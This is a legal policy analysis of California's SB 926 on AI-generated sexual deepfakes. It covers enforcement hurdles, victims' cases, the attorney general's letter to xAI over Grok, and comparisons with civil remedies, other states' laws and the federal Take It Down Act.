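One ruling on AI images suggests that requiring distribution in SB 926 was wise. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing sexual images of minors that the defendant had generated with AI, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The trial judge had found the possession law unconstitutional as applied to him. SB 926 does not criminalize private possession, so it avoids that challenge.

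### Finding the maker and proving the case

Even if the law is constitutional, police have to find out who made the image. More than half of victims do not know who targeted them, according to testimony from RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organization, cited in Minnesota's brief. Mallory Jones, who is quoted in the brief, said that a man took photographs from her Instagram account, turned them into deepfakes and posted them on several pornography sites with her name. She did not find out about the posts for more than seven months, by which time each had hundreds of thousands of views.

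Police can rarely identify an anonymous poster from an account name alone. They may need records from the website, the internet provider and the company behind the nudify app, any of which may be abroad. According to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole Fake Images and Real Victims*, an Ohio man later convicted under federal law had uploaded manipulated images to an anonymous adult website that Dutch authorities took offline in May 2026.

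The maker of a fake image is even harder to bring to court if they live outside California. The state can argue that the crime was completed in California, where the victim suffered the distress. But a county may not want to pay to bring someone from another state for a first-offense misdemeanor. Extradition treaties usually cover only crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, so a maker in another country is unlikely to be prosecuted under this law.

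The May amendment made the law easier to defend in court but harder to enforce. The prosecutor has to prove who created the picture as well as who posted it. The poster can say that a stranger sent it to him, which is a complete defense on the narrow reading of the clause. To disprove this, the prosecutor will need evidence such as app records, a payment or the original photograph on the poster's phone.

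Sometimes the source photograph narrows the list of suspects. Jessica Guistolise told Minnesota legislators that a man she had trusted for over twenty years made pornographic videos and images of her from a family photograph on her private Facebook account. He had done the same to more than eighty other women. A California prosecutor in such a case would still have to prove, for each woman, that he distributed the images and that doing so caused her serious distress.

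Distress is relatively easy to prove if the victim is willing to testify. Fajardo told the jury that she was afraid of losing her job and had spoken of killing herself. She had not seen a professional because she could not afford one, but the court still affirmed the conviction. Another Minnesota witness, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt. But a victim who wants to forget what happened may prefer not to describe it in court, and her testimony is usually the main evidence of distress.

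Prosecutors can also run out of time. The one-year limit in the 2021 law probably applies to the SB 926 offense, which is in the same paragraph as the 2013 offense. The year starts when someone discovers the crime, so the seven months when Jones did not know about it would not have counted. But it starts even if nobody knows who committed the crime, and a search through foreign websites can easily take more than a year. Police departments also have to decide how much detective work to devote to an offense with a usual maximum of six months in jail.

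### Schools and the exemption for minors

The exemption for minors excludes many of the cases that led to the law, and similar cases have continued. Minnesota's brief describes a school where tenth-grade girls reported that boys in their class had made sexually explicit fakes of them with AI software and were circulating the pictures. In October 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled in the case of a young teenager accused of using AI to make three classmates appear nude. It held that the state's child pornography law, before recent amendments, did not cover the images, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025).

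These cases show that the problem extends beyond California, but not how common it is, because victims may not report a picture that has spread only through a group chat, and schools may deal with the offenders without calling the police.

SB 926 can still apply in a school when the person who makes the image is an adult, such as an 18-year-old student or a staff member. Minnesota's brief mentions a school district employee whom federal prosecutors charged with photographing children in his care and turning the pictures into sexual abuse images. If a 15-year-old makes a fake of a classmate, California must rely on school discipline or other laws.

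### The letter to xAI

On 16 January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, invoked section 647(j)(4) against xAI after users had its chatbot, Grok, "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs. His office demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing such images and stop helping others to do so, and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about them (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The office also cited the state's child pornography laws, its civil law on sexual deepfakes and its unfair competition law.

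The announcement does not specify which of the two crimes in section 647(j)(4) xAI had allegedly committed. Only the SB 926 offense fits, and only awkwardly. The demand concerns material that people did not consent to, which is the wording of the civil law, and does not mention distress. A prosecutor would also have to show that xAI itself intentionally created and distributed a particular picture, or knowingly helped a user do so. Many of the images would fall outside the clause because a picture of a woman in a bikini does not show an intimate body part. The office cited an analysis in which more than half of 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing.

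xAI had already limited image editing to paying subscribers, according to CalMatters (2026). A month after the letter, Bonta told Reuters that his office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He said that xAI had deflected responsibility and still allowed paying subscribers to generate some sexualized content, as The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported.

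The January announcement mentions no charge against an individual user under the SB 926 clause. District attorneys and city prosecutors handle most misdemeanors, so the announcement would not reliably show how many such cases exist.

By October 2026, xAI had begun suing people it accused of evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images. When Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over Grok on 23 November, SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that answered for Grok, said that people who attempt to create such material should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). The two states sued under consumer protection statutes, which let them challenge Grok's design without proving who made each picture.

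## How the crime compares with other deepfake laws

SB 926 applies only to adults who both make a fake and distribute it. Other California laws apply to people who pass on fakes they did not make, to the companies behind nudify apps, and to the platforms where fakes spread. Most of these are civil laws, so a defendant who loses pays money but does not go to jail.

### The right to sue

California's civil law on sexual deepfakes, *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019), added section 1708.86 to the Civil Code. *Assembly Bill No. 621*, signed on 13 October 2025, rewrote the section and made it much broader.

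A victim can sue anyone who made and disclosed a fake if that person knew or should have known that she did not consent. She can also sue someone who only forwarded the fake. Before AB 621, she had to show that this person knew she had not consented to its creation, but now it is enough that they should have known.

In a lawsuit, consent means a signed, plain-language agreement that describes the material. The person depicted can withdraw it within three business days unless she had at least 72 hours to review the terms or her lawyer, agent or manager approved the agreement in writing. Informal permission might defeat a prosecution under SB 926, but it would not count as consent in a lawsuit.

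Labels also matter less in a civil case. Under section 1708.86, a disclaimer that the person depicted did not take part in the material or authorize it is no defense. A prominent "AI-generated" label, which might prevent a conviction under SB 926, would therefore probably not protect the maker from having to pay damages. Section 1708.86 also has no exemption for minors, so a victim can sue a 15-year-old classmate whom SB 926 exempts, although the classmate may have little money to pay damages.

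The civil law, section 1708.86, is narrower than the crime in one respect. It defines "disclose" as to publish, make available or distribute material "to the public." Someone who sends a fake to one friend has distributed it under SB 926 but may not have disclosed it under the civil law. Sending it to a group chat of colleagues might or might not count as disclosure.

A victim who wins can recover her actual losses or choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. She can also claim the defendant's profits, punitive damages and her attorney's fees. She has three years from when she discovered the fake, or should have discovered it, to sue.

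AB 621 also lets the attorney general, district attorneys and other public lawyers sue. They can collect $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if there was malice, without proving that anyone suffered harm. If a district attorney cannot prove who made a picture, or the victim does not want to testify about her distress, there may still be a good civil case against the person who posted it.

The law is strictest on services whose primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes. The owner of one of these "nudify" apps counts as having created and disclosed the material, and the law presumes the owner knew there was no consent unless he can produce written consent. If a victim or public prosecutor sends evidence to a company that helps keep the app running, the company has 30 days to stop, or the law presumes it is liable too.

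In July 2026, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores, as Court Watch reporter Peter Beck noted. AB 621's notice procedure would suit such a demand. A general chatbot such as Grok does not fit the law's definition of a deepfake pornography service, but its owner could still be liable for knowingly facilitating a violation. AB 621 does not override Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

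### Reporting, removal and labels

Wahab's SB 981, signed on the same day as SB 926, gives victims a faster and more direct way than a lawsuit to get a picture off the internet. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 981* (2024) requires social media platforms to let California residents who have an account report sexual deepfakes of themselves. The platform must confirm receipt within 48 hours and then has 30 days to decide whether the report has a reasonable basis, or 60 days from the report if circumstances beyond its control cause a delay. It must hide the picture from public view while it decides and remove it if it finds a reasonable basis.

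The law sets no deadline for hiding the picture, so a platform could be slow to act. The procedure requires the victim to have an account and does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages.

SB 981 also has no enforcement clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 981 (Wahab)* (2024), says that people could enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, but successful plaintiffs under that law get only court orders and restitution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill, arguing that platforms would remove lawful material with little review for fear of liability. That is a real risk when a platform must block a picture before deciding whether the complaint is right, although only the person depicted can complain.

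Senator Shannon Grove's SB 1217 would have gone further by creating a state clearinghouse in 2029 to send platforms verified identifiers of intimate images, real or fake, according to CalMatters' *SB 1217* (2026). Platforms would have had to remove matching images within 48 hours and block new uploads of them. A victim could have made one request instead of reporting every copy to every platform. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1217* (2026) names the California Survivor Coalition as the bill's source and lists the state's district attorneys among its supporters. The bill was held in committee on 14 May 2026, according to the California Family Council's *SB 1217*, and GovBuddy's *SB 1217* (2026) shows that it passed neither house.

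SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, governs how AI companies label their systems' output. It took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than first planned, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden label with the system's name, its version and the date of creation. They must also offer users the option of a visible label and provide a free tool for detecting their own systems' output. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

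A hidden label could help a prosecutor under SB 926 by showing that a picture came from a particular app on a particular day, but not who was using it. Small nudify apps may fall below the million-user threshold. SB 1000, which was pending in August, would have abolished the threshold. From January 2027, large platforms must detect embedded labels and show users the information in them, and websites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that do not add the hidden label.

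### Sexual images of minors

Two other 2024 laws, AB 1831 and SB 1381, extended California's child pornography statutes to images of minors that are digitally altered or generated with AI. Those statutes punish possession as well as distribution, and prosecutors can charge possession as a felony. They do not require proof that the child suffered distress, and they have no general exemption for offenders under 18. An adult who makes a fake sexual image of a 15-year-old and keeps it on his phone has not committed the SB 926 offense, which requires distribution, but may have committed a more serious offense under the child pornography statutes.

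The child pornography statutes apply only to images that show sexual conduct, which includes displaying the genitals to arouse the viewer but not bare breasts alone. An adult who distributes a fake topless picture of a teenager under 18 might therefore be guilty only under SB 926.

Victims can also use a separate reporting system for sexual abuse images of children, which AB 1946 revised this year. The governor signed the bill on 10 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1946* (2026). The 21 May version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026), would cut the usual deadline for platforms to act from 30 days to 48 hours and let any user report an image, not only the child shown. A platform whose reporting system broke the rules could owe up to $250,000 a day. These terms are much stronger than SB 981's, so a 17-year-old in a sexual deepfake would have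 a better remedy against a platform than an 18-year-old.

### Other states

According to Beck, almost every state had at least one law regulating deepfakes before Congress acted in the spring of 2025. That total would include states with only an election deepfake law, so it is only a rough guide to how many have a crime like SB 926.

The table compares SB 926 with Florida Statutes section 836.13, first passed in 2022, and two 2023 laws: New York's amendment to Penal Law section 245.15 and Minnesota's section 617.262. For the other three states, the table shows the mental-state rules as first passed.

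| | California (SB 926) | Florida | New York | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is making the image enough? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can a forwarder be guilty? | No, on the narrow reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required mental state | Knew or should have known that serious distress would result | Shared the image willfully and maliciously | Intended to cause harm | Knew or should have known there was no consent |
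| Does a label help the defendant? | Probably, if prominent | No | Possibly, if the image no longer looks realistic | Possibly, if the image no longer looks realistic |
| Are minors exempt? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is it a felony? | No | Yes | No | Only in aggravated cases, such as intent to profit or harass |

Of the four laws, California's punishes the narrowest range of offenders, because it excludes minors and most people who forward the images. The mental state it requires is easier to prove than New York's, but unlike New York, California also requires the victim to have suffered distress.

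A case in Vero Beach, Florida, shows how much difference it makes when creating the images is a separate crime. Police arrested a 37-year-old man on 2 September 2026 and accused him of using AI to turn women's photographs from social media and other websites into sexual images. He first faced eight charges, including three of creating altered sexual depictions and three of promoting them, according to Sebastian Daily (2026). By the end of November, police had identified six women. The man then faced 88 charges and was in jail on a $5.17 million bond, according to Bureau of AI's *Vero Beach man charged with 88 counts* (2026), an incident register that quotes a television report.

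The new total included 39 counts of creating the images and 39 of promoting them. All 78 appear to be felonies, since the other ten charges were misdemeanors. Under SB 926, creating and distributing an image is a single misdemeanor, so 39 images could lead to at most 39 counts.

Florida can also bring charges before anyone shares a picture. In March 2026 a woman found folders of manipulated images of three girls on a Polk County man's phone, and detectives charged him with generating altered sexual depictions and creating child pornography (Tampa Free Press' *Mulberry man jailed after using AI to create explicit photos of children* (2026)). If the subjects had been adults, California could not have charged him under SB 926.

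New York has used its law against websites. On 14 September 2026, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized 12 sites with realistic sexual images of about 1,200 people, mostly celebrities and other public figures. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that Bragg pointed to the 2023 legislation when asked which law his office was using. Bragg said the office could act whenever a site was accessible from Manhattan. A California prosecutor would not have to prove intent to harm, which New York's law requires, but would have to show that a site's owner made the images and that the celebrities in them suffered serious distress.

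Cole also described a trend on X toward slightly altered pictures that show women in more revealing clothes than they wore. SB 926 does not cover most of these pictures because no intimate body part is visible.

States also differ in how they treat young offenders. *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (Offenhartz, 2026) reports that two teenage boys in Pennsylvania received probation in March 2026 for making explicit AI images of classmates at a private school. SB 926 could not have applied to them.

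### The federal Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell from an authentic one. If the image depicts an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that what it shows is not a matter of public concern. They must also show that the publication was intended to cause, or did cause, psychological, financial or reputational harm.

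Actual harm is enough without intent, and the requirement that the publisher knew, or had reason to know, that the victim expected privacy applies to real images. Some summaries get this wrong, as others do with SB 926. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1946 says that intent to harm and the privacy requirement are both necessary.

For images of minors, the prosecution must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The Act also punishes threats to publish a forgery, which SB 926 does not. The same committee staff noted a drafting error in the Act that makes it unclear whether an image of a sexual act qualifies when no intimate body part is exposed. A bill to fix the error was pending in Congress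 in June 2026.

The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a request from the victim or someone authorized to act for her. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties and has set up a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests.

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act. He sent AI-generated sexual images to women he knew and to their relatives, demanded real nudes, and threatened to send the fakes to friends and family if the women refused. Meanwhile, he offered sympathy to one victim who did not know he was responsible. Beck dates his guilty plea to 14 July 2026, but Offenhartz reported in May that he had been convicted a month earlier. Cole reports that he was sentenced to 15 years in September. Most of that term must be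 for his other crimes, two counts of cyberstalking and one of producing child abuse material, because the forgery charge involved adults and carried at most two years.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two apparently unconnected men. They accused a 51-year-old from New Jersey of publishing at least 240 albums of AI pornography showing female politicians and performers, and a 20-year-old from Texas of publishing about 113 albums of at least 50 women, some made from high school yearbook pictures. Each man's pages had more than a million views. The FBI linked the older man to his account by comparing his profile picture with motor vehicle records, a method that will not work against a more careful poster.

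A California district attorney cannot file charges under the Act but can refer a case to federal prosecutors. Referral makes most sense when the offender lives in another state, threatened the victim, or shared a fake that someone else made. It would also help if the picture damaged the victim's reputation but she could not show serious distress. California law generally bars a state prosecution after a federal conviction or acquittal for the same act, so the two offices should decide early which will take the case.

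The early federal defendants allegedly had many victims or kept harassing people after police intervened. Federal prosecutors may be less interested in a man who posts one fake of a coworker to a group chat, but SB 926 suits that case well.

A victim does not have to choose between state and federal law in the same way. The federal procedure is usually the better starting point for removal, because its 48-hour deadline is much shorter than SB 981's 30 days. For damages, she will need to sue under section 1708.86, because the federal civil claim for intimate images did not cover AI fakes as of June 2026. The bill that would fix the drafting error would also extend that claim to AI fakes.
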